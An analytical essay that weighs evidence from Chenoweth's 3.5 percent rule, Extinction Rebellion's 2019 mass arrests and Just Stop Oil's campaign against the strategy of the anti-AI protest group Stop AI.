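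These explanations are reasonable, but they came after the fact, and a rule with an exemption for governments with strong allies is less useful to someone planning a campaign. Brunei is also an odd exception. The rebels were armed and numbered only about 4,000, so the revolt doesn't count against a rule about peaceful protest. But it took place well within the years the original dataset covered, and Chenoweth had found no failures above the threshold in that data. The first version of the dataset must have either missed the revolt or recorded it as smaller.

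### Crowds as a sign that a government is losing

Even if every campaign above 3.5 percent had succeeded, that would not show that the crowds caused the success. People are more willing to protest against a government that looks weak, because they are less likely to be shot and more likely to win. A government in firm control can often break up a movement long before it reaches 3.5 percent.

Enormous crowds can be associated with success even when they don't cause it. Suppose that in 40 of 100 campaigns the government is so weak that it will fall whatever the protesters do, and in the other 60 it will survive. People can sense the weakness, and in 10 of the 40 cases they come out in enormous numbers. A researcher would find that every campaign with an enormous crowd succeeded, and that most of the successes had smaller crowds. Chenoweth reported the same pattern in 2020.

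According to Commons Library, a very large turnout can bring about change by disrupting the economy and the work of government, showing the rest of the public how much sympathy the movement has, and persuading members of the elite to switch sides. Chenoweth described to Krugman how this happened in East Germany. People who had kept quiet for years looked out of the window, saw hundreds of thousands in the square and realized that the government was fragile. More of them joined, and the government fell within days. The crowd was a symptom of the government's weakness and also made it worse. The 3.5 percent rule cannot separate the two, because it relates only peak turnout to the outcome. The dataset also covers factors such as repression and defections by the security forces, but the rule leaves them out.

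Researchers have better evidence about ordinary politics. Economists studying the Tea Party rallies of April 2009 compared places where it rained with places where it stayed dry, since rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. The dry places had bigger rallies and later voted more heavily Republican. So rally size has some effect of its own, at least on elections.

Rupert Read, a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, raised a related problem in a speech to members in December 2019. Read said the movements in the data had all been trying to win over their countries, and that reaching 3.5 percent was a side effect rather than a goal. Matthews calls this the first significant challenge to the rule from within Extinction Rebellion. Chenoweth made much the same point to Krugman, who answered with a saying from economics that "empirical regularities work perfectly until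 people notice them".

A movement risks pursuing 3.5 percent participation without the popularity that used to come with it. In the 2020 paper, Chenoweth warned that this could produce "a loud but wildly unpopular minority". Tanner uses Black Lives Matter as an American comparison. Support for the movement peaked at 67 percent in June 2020, and between 15 and 26 million people took part in its protests that summer. On these figures, even this very large movement had several supporters who did not protest for every one who did.

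This fits badly with Hallam's view that it does not matter much if most people dislike a protest, though he may be right about how to find committed organizers. The record he and Stop AI cite comes from movements that probably had many more sympathizers than participants, and nobody knows how often an unpopular movement with 3.5 percent participation would win.

### Missing failures and recent defeats

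Some critics doubt the dataset because a failed peaceful campaign may leave almost no trace, while a failed armed revolt leaves bodies, trials and newspaper reports. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, compares the problem to a man looking for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq listed 13 South American campaigns that he thought Chenoweth and Stephan had overlooked. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth acknowledged some omissions but replied that Lehoucq might have used different criteria.

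Dworschak then tested how much such omissions could matter. He reran the book's eight main statistical models and found no significant advantage for nonviolence in three of them. The two most detailed models used only 134 of the 323 campaigns, because the other campaigns lacked some of the necessary data. In the more detailed of the models that did show an advantage, adding one imaginary failed nonviolent campaign usually made that advantage statistically insignificant.

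This is less damaging than it sounds because the model compares violent and nonviolent campaigns of the same size, and size is supposed to be the main advantage of nonviolence. When Dworschak stopped holding size constant, it took more added failures to overturn the result, though other unmeasured factors could still explain it. He concludes that the book's statistics are inconclusive, but says this does not mean civil resistance fails.

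His tables do give some support to the idea that larger campaigns are more likely to succeed. In the same model, a campaign with twice as many participants had roughly 30 percent better odds of success, other things being equal. The model assumes that the odds rise smoothly with size, so it could not detect a sudden jump at 3.5 percent. But a smooth rise would be enough to explain the record. Very large campaigns would nearly always win, somewhat smaller ones would win a little less often, and 3.5 percent would just be the level above which one sample happened to contain no failures.

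Unrecorded failures are probably a smaller problem for the rule than for the comparison with violence, because historians are unlikely to overlook a protest by 3.5 percent of a large country's population. They could overlook one in a very small country, as the case of Brunei suggests.

In the original data, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns rose from 40 percent in the 1940s to about 70 percent in the early 2000s. It fell in the 2010s, and Chenoweth told Krugman that movements against autocratic governments have continued to lose more often than they did in the "golden era". Chenoweth suspects that these governments have adapted after studying how earlier ones fell. Tanner reports that Chenoweth also suggests the internet lets organizers fill a square quickly without first building the local groups and leadership that keep a campaign going under pressure. If so, a crowd of a given size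 is weaker evidence of a movement's strength than it was in 1986.

### Policy demands in democracies

Matthews, who belonged to Extinction Rebellion in New Zealand, argued that the group was misusing the research by applying it to elected governments. An autocrat who faces a mass movement has few options besides repression, which can backfire and turn soldiers and officials against him. Elected governments can also grant part of a demand, offer a movement's leaders a role, set up a consultation or wait for the next election. Their soldiers also have little reason to switch sides over a climate target.

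Matthews also thought that the rule had done practical harm by steering the group toward mass disruption in capital cities and away from lobbying, local campaigns and direct action against fossil fuel producers. This part of his argument is weaker. He shows from the group's documents that its leaders cited the rule constantly, but they might have chosen mass arrests without it, and he had no data showing that the alternatives work better. He also quotes a 2016 radio interview in which Chenoweth answered "we don't know yet" when asked whether the findings extend to campaigns over issues such as war, nuclear weapons or economic justice.

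The evidence from individual cases is mixed. On 15 February 2003, by official estimates, about 1.3 million people marched in Barcelona and 660,000 in Madrid against the coming invasion of Iraq. Those two marches alone drew more than 4 percent of Spain's population. The Spanish government supported the invasion anyway and later sent troops. They came home in 2004, after voters elected a new government that had promised to withdraw them.

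In New Zealand, about 170,000 people, almost exactly 3.5 percent of the population, joined a climate strike on 27 September 2019. Greenpeace New Zealand announced that this was "enough to change our world". Six weeks later parliament passed a bill that the government had already introduced in May. It set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, with a weaker target for methane from livestock.

The largest American example is the first Earth Day, in April 1970, when an estimated 20 million people, about a tenth of the population, attended rallies, classes and clean-ups. By the end of the year Congress had passed a much stronger Clean Air Act. But a senator had proposed the day, and President Nixon had already signed a major environmental law that January. In both New Zealand and the United States, politicians were moving in the protesters' direction before the mass protests. In Spain the government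 was not moving that way, and it took an election to change the policy.

American protesters have nevertheless adopted 3.5 percent as a target in their opposition to President Trump. According to The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?*, organizers often say "We're trying to reach 3.5 percent". In Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), one organizer said it had become "kind of a golden rule". The "No Kings" protests of 18 October 2025 drew nearly 7 million people, or about 2 percent of the population.

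Chenoweth spoke to Krugman four days later and was encouraging about the protests but cautioned that 3.5 percent is "not a magic number". One day of widespread protest can shift public opinion, election turnout and people's willingness to run for office. These shifts are usually modest, but they can be enough to decide a close American election. Successful campaigns have typically taken a few years.

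Chenoweth also gave an example that is more useful to Stop AI than the 3.5 percent rule. In June 2025, about 175 people protested in Gillette, Wyoming, in a county that had voted overwhelmingly for Trump. They faced hostile counter-protesters, but protested again in October. Chenoweth called this a "costly signal", meaning that the protesters showed their commitment by taking a risk, and said it might have different effects from a larger protest in a friendlier place. Protesters who accept arrest also send a costly signal. But the Gillette protesters sent theirs to neighbors who knew them and disagreed with them, while most Americans will never meet anyone who has sat down in front of OpenAI.

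### Twelve million people

In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people out of 342 million. Stop AI's 35 protesters would have to double more than 18 times to reach that number. A crowd of 500, which is large for an AI protest, would still have to double about 15 times. Starting with 14 times as many people saves fewer than four doublings, so a good turnout at the next march would not bring a movement much closer to the target.

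The later doublings are also likely to be harder than the early ones. A group of 20 can grow to 40 if its members ask their friends. The last doubling starts at 6 million people, nearly the size of the October 2025 protests, which were about a president whom every American knows and tens of millions strongly dislike. An AI movement would have to bring out twice as many people on one day over a risk that experts dispute.

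Even with 12 million people in the streets, Stop AI could not cite the historical record as evidence that it would win. It is making a policy demand in a democracy. It wants a permanent ban on a technology that private companies are building, which would need votes in Congress and probably agreements with other countries. Stop AI calls the US government tyrannical, but that does not change how the government makes laws or what it would take to change legislators' votes.

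Part of Chenoweth's explanation of how movements win does carry over. Every ruler depends on people who could refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials, business owners and workers. Chenoweth told Krugman that when South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, trade unions called people to the parliament overnight and by morning could credibly threaten a general strike. The generals and others around the president concluded that the plan would not work. The president was later impeached, with some help from his own party. The unions' leverage came from the work their members could stop doing, and they used it before anyone knew whether 3.5 percent of the country was protesting.

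AI companies also depend on the cooperation of researchers, investors, customers, chip suppliers, electricity companies and local governments that approve data centers. Many of these groups are far smaller than 12 million people. If a few hundred of the most skilled researchers refused to work on superintelligence, they might slow a company down more than a very large march would, although competitors could carry on and the company might increasingly use AI for research. Remmelt Ellen's hope that many communities would restrict the data, labor and hardware available to AI companies is closer to this account of power than Stop AI's population target.

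Persuading employees of AI companies to withhold their cooperation is not easy. Chenoweth, in *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*, describes the companies that hold the most sophisticated AI as the "largest, wealthiest, and least-regulated" the world has ever seen. They can pay very well for cooperation. A movement also has to reach their employees, which it cannot do by blockading a closed office.

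## Extinction Rebellion's mass arrests of 2019

On 15 April 2019, members of Extinction Rebellion blocked several major roads in central London and stayed for about ten days. Police made more than 1,100 arrests. Roger Hallam, the group's main tactician, had planned for arrests on that scale. In *Common Sense for the 21st Century*, a booklet whose first draft is also dated 15 April, Hallam (2019) argued that thirty years of lobbying had failed to stop emissions from rising and that only a rebellion could now cut them in time.

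### How mass arrest is supposed to work

Hallam's plan was for thousands of people to gather in the capital, where the government and the national media are, and peacefully block the streets until the government negotiated. He wanted 5,000 to 10,000 people at the start, and 20,000 near government buildings on at least one day. The goal was a citizens' assembly, a body of randomly chosen people who would take over climate policy from Parliament.

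The plan is meant to leave the government with no good option, because the crowd should grow whether the police tolerate the protesters or arrest them. Hallam imagined 1,000 arrests in a day, with millions of people hearing about them. If 5 million people heard, one in 5,000 would be enough to replace everyone arrested, and the crowd would grow if more came.

Duration matters for the same reason. A march that ends after a day puts little strain on the authorities, however large it is, while an occupation gives sympathizers time to hear about it and travel. Hallam pointed to Leipzig in 1989, where by his account weekly demonstrations grew from about 6,500 people to 105,000 in three weeks. He claimed that a government was "highly likely to collapse" or concede major changes after one or two weeks of such action. Successful campaigns in Erica Chenoweth's research have typically taken a few years.

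Hallam also valued arrest as a sacrifice. He advised protesters to stop using locks and other equipment and to block roads with only their bodies, because people respond more strongly to someone who looks vulnerable. Stop AI's steel chain went against this advice. He warned that shutting down a country would not be enough if few people supported the cause, so he cared more about public sympathy than his admirers sometimes suggest.

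The plan needed cooperative police. Before Extinction Rebellion blocked five London bridges in November 2018, its organizers met officers and told them what would happen. Hallam estimated that about 80 percent of the participants were new to this kind of protest, and he thought rough treatment would have put them off doing it again. Arrest therefore had to be serious enough to count as a sacrifice without deterring beginners.

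The police could also choose not to arrest anyone. In March 2019, protesters poured red paint on the ground outside Downing Street to represent the blood of their children. Hallam had expected arrests, since this was plainly criminal damage, but the police made none. He concluded that they wanted to deny the group publicity. Officers can easily avoid making arrests when a protest is small and brief, which is a weakness in the supposed dilemma for police.

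### The example of Birmingham

Hallam's main American example is the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Martin Luther King's own arrest had made little impression, and organizers struggled to recruit adults, so they turned to schoolchildren. Thousands left class to march illegally. Hallam writes that police arrested 1,000 on the first day and 3,000 on the second, that still more came to "fill the jails", and that the city's segregation policies ended within a week.

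This is the clearest case in the booklet of protesters overwhelming a jail system, but Hallam leaves out a lot. Black residents were also boycotting downtown stores, and it was mainly the white business leaders who negotiated a settlement. Photographs of police dogs and fire hoses turned on children had shocked the country. The settlement promised to desegregate lunch counters, fitting rooms and other store facilities over the following months. This was a major victory, but segregation in the city was far from over.

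In London in 2019, the police were mostly polite, and storekeepers near the blocked roads could not grant what the protesters wanted. Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025, which would have meant rebuilding most of the economy in six years.

### April 2019

The protesters' main sites were Parliament Square, Marble Arch, Oxford Circus and Waterloo Bridge. They turned the bridge into a community garden, according to DeSmog's *Rebels With a Cause* (2019). Others glued themselves to trains and to the home of the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn. About 10,000 people took part, according to an estimate cited in *Extinction Rebellion's disobedient environmental citizenism* (Hayes, Cammiss and colleagues, 2024).

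Police made 1,148 arrests of 1,076 people, most of whom had disobeyed a police order restricting where the protest could continue. Prosecutors charged more than 900, according to *£37 million cost of Extinction Rebellion protests a ‘horrendous strain’* (Thompson, 2019), which put the cost of policing at £16 million. An earlier figure of £7 million, in ITV News' *Extinction Rebellion protests cost police extra £7m, Met boss says* (2019), covered only extra spending, such as overtime and barriers. The larger figure presumably includes the ordinary pay of officers diverted from other work.

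The courts coped with the caseload by spreading it out. For nineteen weeks, the City of London Magistrates' Court set aside two courtrooms every Friday to take pleas from 851 of the defendants, about 45 a day. Hayes and colleagues attended seven of those Fridays and found that twice as many people pleaded guilty as did not. A guilty plea took about ten minutes, including a speech by the defendant. The usual result was a six-month conditional discharge, meaning no punishment unless the person offended again in that time, and a bill of about £105.

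If every defendant had pleaded not guilty, the court would have needed hundreds of trials, but most pleaded guilty. One man told the judge he was doing so "so the arresting officer can spend more time policing on the streets". Breaking the law to disrupt London and then trying to save police time makes sense as an act of conscience, but not as an attempt to overload the state.

Mass arrest also produced very few jury trials, because English magistrates decide minor charges without a jury. In *Sid's Sandwich*, Blackler counted more than two thousand prosecutions of Extinction Rebellion protesters over three years and only seven completed trials in the Crown Court, where juries sit. A protester in California has a better chance of reaching a jury, because even a misdemeanor there carries the right to one.

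### What followed

Members of Extinction Rebellion met the environment secretary, Michael Gove, on 30 April and came away disappointed. The next day, the House of Commons approved a non-binding Labour motion declaring a climate emergency. In June, Parliament changed the country's legal target for 2050 from an 80 percent cut in emissions to net zero.

The protest probably deserves some credit for the declaration, which came within a week of the occupation's end and met part of the group's first demand, although local councils had been making similar declarations since the previous November. The group has a weaker claim to credit for the net zero law. Ministers had asked their official climate advisers about a tougher target in October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion had blocked any bridges, and the advisers recommended net zero by 2050 on 2 May. The protests may have made the target easier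 for politicians to accept, but the date was 25 years later than the protesters wanted.

Public concern about the environment also rose. Before the protest, about 17 percent of people in national polls named the environment as one of the three most important issues facing the country. Afterward about 27 percent did. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, think the protest was mainly responsible, because the rise coincided with it and not with a major school strike.

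But the timing of the polls cannot separate the effect of the protest from the effects of two other events that spring. David Attenborough's BBC documentary about climate change aired on 18 April, the fourth day of the occupation, and Greta Thunberg spoke in Parliament on 23 April. The school strikes she had started were also under way, and their organizers counted more than 1.4 million participants worldwide in 2019.

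### Kenward and Brick's study

To find better evidence, Ben Kenward and Cameron Brick surveyed a nationally representative sample before, during and after the protest, and ran an experiment on how news about it affected people.

The survey began with 832 people, of whom 540 answered again during the protest and 442 answered a few weeks after it. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9 percent before the protest to 48 percent during it and 50 percent afterward. The table shows how attitudes changed from before the protest to after it, in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers normally vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. A positive number in the last column means that people became more polarized, moving further from the average.

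| Attitude | Change in average | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about the environment | 0.16 (significant) | 0.08 |
| Dissatisfaction with government action | 0.01 | -0.05 |
| Support for the disruption | 0.15 | 0.36 (significant) |
| Intention to take part in activism | -0.05 | 0.18 (significant) |
| Support for a citizens' assembly | 0.16 | 0.25 |

(Kenward and Brick weighted these sizes to match the population but did not weight the significance tests, which is partly why a change of 0.16 can be significant in one row and not in another.)

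The rise in concern is real but small, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. It is also hard to attribute to the protest, because concern rose no more among people who had learned of Extinction Rebellion than among those who still hadn't heard of it. Some of the second group may have known about the blocked roads without knowing who was responsible, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from the protest.

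For the experiment, Kenward and Brick recruited 1,441 other people in the first hours of the occupation, before most of them had seen much news about it, and randomly assigned them to a BBC report, a Daily Mail article, a video made by Extinction Rebellion or an unrelated clip about Shakespeare's house. None of the coverage raised average concern about the environment. The group's video raised support for disruption by 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and also increased dissatisfaction with the government, but it raised intention to take part in activism by only 0.1 standard deviations. The BBC report slightly increased support for disruption, and the Mail article slightly reduced intention to take part in activism.

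Extinction Rebellion paid for the study with money from a private donor, and Kenward had joined the protest himself, which could have biased the results. Bias is less likely because the researchers registered most of their hypotheses and methods before analyzing the data, and the data are public. *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (2022) provides some corroboration. It compared people who happened to answer a separate survey at different times around the protest and, according to Kenward and Brick, found that opposition to national climate measures fell.

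The results fit poorly with Hallam's theory, which depends on turning an audience into participants. Kenward and Brick conclude that disruptive protest creates passive support much more easily than active support. A survey of 832 people is too small, though, to detect the one recruit in 5,000 that Hallam's theory might require. The occupation itself was a more direct test. Extinction Rebellion ended it on 25 April without the runaway growth that Hallam had predicted, although another study found that more local groups formed afterward.

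### October 2019

The group returned for two weeks in October, and police made 1,828 arrests. Policing it had cost the Metropolitan Police at least £21 million by 22 October, which brought the cost of the two protests to £37 million, more than twice the annual budget of the force's violent crime taskforce. Thompson reports that nearly 8,000 of its officers worked on the operation, with help from 38 other forces. The commissioner, Cressida Dick, said some investigations would take longer and others would probably never happen.

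Mass arrest strained the police, but they had also learned from April. The Conversation describes trained removal teams and much faster use of arrest powers, with more than twice as many arrests in the first four days as in the same period in April. Police then banned Extinction Rebellion's protests throughout London. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in November, after the protests were over.

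The strain led the government to change the law on protest. In 2020, the home secretary asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces handled demonstrations. Its report, *Getting the balance right?*, cited the £37 million and gave qualified support to five government proposals for tougher protest laws. Parliament passed major new restrictions in 2022 and 2023. Hallam had expected the government to negotiate once it was overstretched, but it gave the police more powers instead.

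The worst moment for the group came on 17 October, when protesters climbed onto a train at Canning Town, in east London, during the morning rush hour. Angry commuters dragged them down. Many members had opposed the action, and a train was an odd target for a climate group, since electric trains are one of the cleaner ways to travel. Kenward and Brick note that the action disproportionately affected poor and ethnic minority Londoners and probably damaged the group's popularity. The movement's growth slowed afterward.

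Canning Town was a tiny part of a protest involving thousands of people, yet it became one of its best-known episodes. This suggests that a movement's reputation can depend heavily on its least popular action, even one that most members dislike.

### Who can afford to be arrested

The train protest reinforced an existing complaint that Extinction Rebellion's tactics suited people who had little to lose from being arrested. Of the April arrestees who gave their ethnicity, about 95 percent were white and only five people identified as Black, according to police figures that Hayes and colleagues obtained. For *A New Climate Movement?*, Saunders, Doherty and Hayes surveyed participants in both 2019 protests. The University of Exeter described the participants as overwhelmingly middle class, with about 85 percent holding a degree.

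A comfortable retiree can easily pay a £105 bill, but a conviction can be much more serious for an immigrant or for someone whose employer checks criminal records. Hayes and colleagues think willingness to risk arrest probably depends on a person's age, free time, money and responsibilities. Only one defendant they watched acknowledged this privilege. Experts told DeSmog in 2019 that arrests needed to be part of a wider, more inclusive strategy.

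One answer is that most participants were never arrested. If 10,000 people took part in April, roughly nine in ten were not charged, and a movement can reasonably ask those with the least to lose to take the greatest risks. Birmingham's organizers similarly recruited children, who had no jobs to lose. But those children lived under segregation, so their arrests drew attention to people the policy harmed. Extinction Rebellion's defendants often told the court they were acting for their children and grandchildren, which is sincere but easier for a hostile onlooker to dismiss.

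Arrest also shows less commitment when the consequences are minor. A protester who risks a career shows more commitment than one who risks £105, but a movement that needs thousands of arrests has to keep the risk low. Hallam wanted arrests to be numerous and to look like sacrifices, and it is difficult to achieve both.

### "We Quit"

On 31 December 2022, Extinction Rebellion UK announced in *WE QUIT* that it would "temporarily shift away from public disruption as a primary tactic". It credited disruption with raising the alarm, but said that very little had changed and emissions were still rising. It also argued that building numbers and alliances was a radical act when the state was criminalizing protest. CNN (2023) reported that the group hoped to attract people its earlier tactics might have alienated.

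The statement promised to "prioritise attendance over arrest" and called for 100,000 people to come to Parliament on 21 April 2023. This kept the large crowd and the capital city from Hallam's plan but dropped the lawbreaking. The organizers compared the event, which they named the Big One, to the protests that preceded the fall of the Berlin Wall, according to The New York Review of Books.

The Big One lasted four days and was supported by more than 200 organizations. The organizers counted tens of thousands of people on the busiest day. Saunders, Doherty and colleagues (2024), in *Who Participated in the Big One?*, surveyed 611 participants and found that 18 percent had never been to a climate demonstration before, but about two-thirds had already protested with Extinction Rebellion. Extinction Rebellion had mobilized 35 percent of the participants, compared with 5 percent for Greenpeace,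 the next largest source, so the supporting organizations brought in fewer new people than their number suggested.

Most participants doubted that the event had worked. Nearly two-thirds said it had done little or nothing to make ministers more serious about the climate, and almost three in four were equally pessimistic about winning citizens' assemblies. The government did not grant the group's demands.

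The survey also provides a rough test of the complaint that the risk of arrest excludes less privileged people. If that risk had been the main thing keeping them away, a lawful, family-friendly protest should have drawn a noticeably different crowd. The researchers did think it was more racially diverse than earlier climate demonstrations, though people of color were still underrepresented. But 85 percent of participants had a degree or were studying for one, almost the same as in 2019. The risk of arrest probably kept some people away, but something else about the movement, perhaps its culture or the issue itself, probably kept away many more.

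### Arrests by the thousand and by the handful

Stop AI's blockade in February 2025 led to three arrests. San Francisco has less than a tenth of London's population, so a load comparable to London's in April 2019 would have been about 100 arrests in ten days. To reach that, Stop AI would have had to repeat its blockade about 35 times, replacing anyone a judge ordered to stay away. Even that many arrests might not have overwhelmed the courts, since London's courts handled their share of the 2019 load with two courtrooms on Fridays.

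In his booklet, Hallam wrote that small, high-risk actions by groups such as Greenpeace had done little to change government policy, and that "radical change is primarily a numbers game". He thought dramatic acts could be effective only once thousands of people were taking part in civil disobedience.

Hallam did see one use for small numbers of arrests, which was to publicize the date of the main protest, when thousands of people would come to the capital. Before that date, a few people would break the law repeatedly, use their court appearances to make speeches about the crisis, and go to jail. Stop AI's plan of repeated blockades, custody and a trial about extinction is very close to this, but Stop AI had neither a date for a mass protest nor thousands of people to join one.

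## Just Stop Oil: small disruptive protests and public opinion

Three years after Hallam dismissed small, high-risk actions, he co-founded Just Stop Oil, which relied on them. Many of its protests involved a few dozen people, and some of the most famous involved only two. The group claimed victory when it ended its campaign in 2025, and Stop AI has cited that victory as proof that a tiny share of the population can be enough to win.

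### From oil terminals to art galleries

Just Stop Oil formed in February 2022 with one demand, that the British government stop approving new oil and gas projects. At first its supporters tried to obstruct the industry itself. Over three days that April they disrupted seven oil facilities near London and Birmingham by climbing on tankers, entering loading bays and sitting in access roads, according to JURIST's *UK police arrest over 200 climate protesters* (2022). Police in Essex alone made nearly 200 arrests. Oil companies soon obtained court orders against protests at their terminals, and the group increasingly protested at places that had little to do with oil.

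On 14 October 2022, two Just Stop Oil supporters threw tomato soup over Vincent van Gogh's *Sunflowers* at the National Gallery in London and glued their hands to the wall. Glass protected the painting, but the frame suffered some damage. Other supporters stopped a match at the world snooker championship with orange powder, marched slowly in front of traffic and threw colored cornflour over Stonehenge.

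In The New World's *Just Stop Oil*, one activist complains that she locked herself to an oil tanker for 36 hours and nothing happened, but her best friend threw soup at a van Gogh and "we're in the news for months". That is only one person's impression, but it describes a choice between obstruction and publicity that Stop AI never made. Just Stop Oil chose publicity, and by about the end of its first year 92 percent of Britons had heard of it, according to Bindman's *Climate activists take the brunt of police crackdown on protests*.

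Just Stop Oil's campaign was much larger than its individual protests. During 32 days of disruption in the autumn of 2022, London police made 677 arrests and charged 111 people. From 7 to 10 November, supporters climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway that circles London (Garden Court Chambers, *Six Just Stop Oil protestors found not guilty*). Lynch (2024), in *Fury at ‘weak’ justice for eco mob*, counted 3,122 arrests from the group's founding to June 2024, or about 110 a month. The group's funding came at first mainly from the Climate Emergency Fund, an American organization that supports disruptive climate protest. Stop AI copied Just Stop Oil's typical protest but lacked the kind of organization that allowed the group to keep repeating it.

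On 27 March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would be "hanging up the hi vis", the orange vests its supporters wore. Its statement, reproduced in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), invited everyone to a last protest on 26 April and promised not to push for arrest, because the risk of arrest kept people away. Extinction Rebellion had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier.

Just Stop Oil said it was stopping because it had succeeded. The BBC's *Just Stop Oil was policed to extinction* gives a different explanation in its title, and calls the group one of the country's "most reviled" campaigning organizations. The group denied that it was stopping because its supporters had been imprisoned, but it had struggled to recruit once prison became likely.

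### The claim to have ended new licenses

In the same statement the group said that its "initial demand to end new oil and gas is now government policy". Dunne (2023), in *Factcheck*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, traced the policy to 2021, before Just Stop Oil existed, which makes the claim look weaker. That year the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, promised a "hard-edged timetable" for ending oil and gas exploration in the North Sea, though he would not give an end date.

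Starmer was more definite in January 2023, when he told the World Economic Forum that a Labour government would allow no new investment in oil and gas (Euronews, *Davos 2023-Starmer says no new UK oil and gas investment*, 2023). Before his Edinburgh speech that June, Labour confirmed that it would not grant licenses to explore new fields (Carbon Brief, *Keir Starmer pledges to end North Sea exploration*). The party put the pledge in its 2024 manifesto and won the election that July.

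When Just Stop Oil declared victory, the new government was still consulting on how to carry out the pledge. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero had opened the consultation three weeks earlier with *Building the North Sea’s Energy Future* (2025), and the government published its decision in November in the *North Sea Future Plan* (2025). The government has kept to that decision so far. The fact-checking charity Full Fact found in an October 2026 update to *Has the government issued new licences to explore new oil and gas* (2025) that Labour had issued no new exploration licenses.

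But Labour adopted a narrower policy than Just Stop Oil had demanded. The group wanted an end to new consents as well as new licenses, and a company with a license to explore still needs consent to develop a field and produce from it. On 21 October 2026, the energy secretary cleared the way for production at Jackdaw, a gas field that already had a license, according to EconoTimes' *UK Approves Jackdaw Gas Output, Leaves Rosebank Consent Unresolved* (2026). In early December, ministers had still not decided whether to allow drilling at Rosebank, one of the largest undeveloped British oil fields, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Says Rosebank Decision Will Come Soon Amid Delay Reports* (2026). The government also plans to let companies drill in areas next to existing fields, as the North Sea Transition Authority's *Licensing and consents system* explains.

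The group's other claims are even weaker. It said the courts had ruled new licenses unlawful, but a Scottish court had only struck down the consents for Rosebank and Jackdaw. Greenpeace and another campaign group had brought that case, and the companies were free to apply again. Just Stop Oil also said it had kept more than 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground. Dunne reports that a British license takes 28 years on average to produce any oil or gas, so a license that Labour declined to issue in 2024 would typically have led to production in about 2052, which leaves a later government plenty of time to change the policy.

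Just Stop Oil no longer seems satisfied with an end to new licenses. Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months* describes how about 60 supporters, who argued that this did not go far enough, blocked a road outside Parliament on 2 September 2026 after a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised the possibility of more drilling.

### How much credit the group deserves

The best argument for giving Just Stop Oil some credit for Labour's policy is the timing. Starmer hardened his position in January 2023, three months after the soup protest and two months after the M25 protests, when almost everyone in the country had heard of the group. Conservative ministers also linked the group to the policy. Grant Shapps, then energy secretary, called Labour's pledge a "Just Stop Oil plan", and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the group's "eco-zealots" appeared to be writing Starmer's energy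 policy. These remarks are weak evidence of influence because the Conservatives stood to gain from associating Labour with an unpopular group, whether or not the association was real.

There were also many other reasons for Labour to make the pledge. Dunne lists several:

- In 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, concluded that a world on course for net zero by 2050 had no room for new oil and gas expansion.
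- A review led by a Conservative former minister and a parliamentary committee with a Conservative chair both recommended an end date for new licenses.
- France, Ireland, Portugal and Denmark had already announced that they would stop issuing them.
- In a May 2023 poll, 40 percent of adults supported Labour's pledge and 22 percent opposed it.

In UKERC's *Keir Starmer hasn’t really called time on North Sea oil and gas*, energy researchers added a financial reason, that new fields could lose their value as demand falls. They called Labour's position "not a bolt from the blue". Greenpeace's response to the speech, *Starmer at Davos*, credited the visible effects of climate change, gas companies' profits and rising public support for climate action. Greenpeace was not a neutral judge of which campaigners deserved credit, but its explanation fits the dates.

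Labour would probably have made a similar pledge without Just Stop Oil. The group may have made the demand more familiar and the pledge more definite, but it may also have made the pledge harder to defend, since Labour spent part of that summer denying that it took orders from Just Stop Oil. Dale Vince, a businessman who had funded both the party and the group, stopped funding Just Stop Oil in October 2023, saying that anything that fed the Conservatives' culture war was counterproductive. Even Hallam told the Guardian, "Our impact may seem marginal", in an interview that e-mc2.gr's *What next for climate activism* reproduces.

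Hallam had also co-founded Insulate Britain, which blocked the M25 and other roads in the autumn of 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. It used tactics similar to Just Stop Oil's and declared its campaign a failure. If Just Stop Oil counts as a precedent for Stop AI, Insulate Britain should too. One likely difference between the two British groups is that Just Stop Oil demanded something a major party was already moving toward. Neither major American party has adopted a permanent ban on AGI.

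### The M25 survey

Protesters can also help a cause by changing public opinion, even if they don't win their demand. Sociologists have long suspected that radical groups do this partly by helping moderate ones. The radical flank effect is the change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its radical groups, and it can be positive or negative. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970. He found that moderate groups received more money when radical action was at its height (cited in Waging Nonviolence, 2022). But donations could have risen because civil rights had become the biggest issue in the country.

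Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Ozden looked for the effect in the M25 protests of November 2022 and published their results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. They surveyed 1,415 people before the protests and again afterward. They chose Friends of the Earth, an environmental organization that campaigns within the law, as the moderate group. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased also tended to support Friends of the Earth more and to identify with it more.

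The team's earlier account, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, gives p-values of 0.004 for support and 0.007 for identification. If awareness of Just Stop Oil were unrelated to views of Friends of the Earth, chance would produce a link at least this strong in fewer than one survey in a hundred.

Surveying the same people twice ruled out the explanation that the second survey had reached greener people. But the researchers had no comparison group that the protests could not reach. The annual United Nations climate summit also opened on 6 November, the day before Just Stop Oil supporters began climbing the gantries. Someone who paid more attention to climate news that week would have heard more about the group and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth because of the summit. The summit could also explain why support for climate policies rose between the two surveys.

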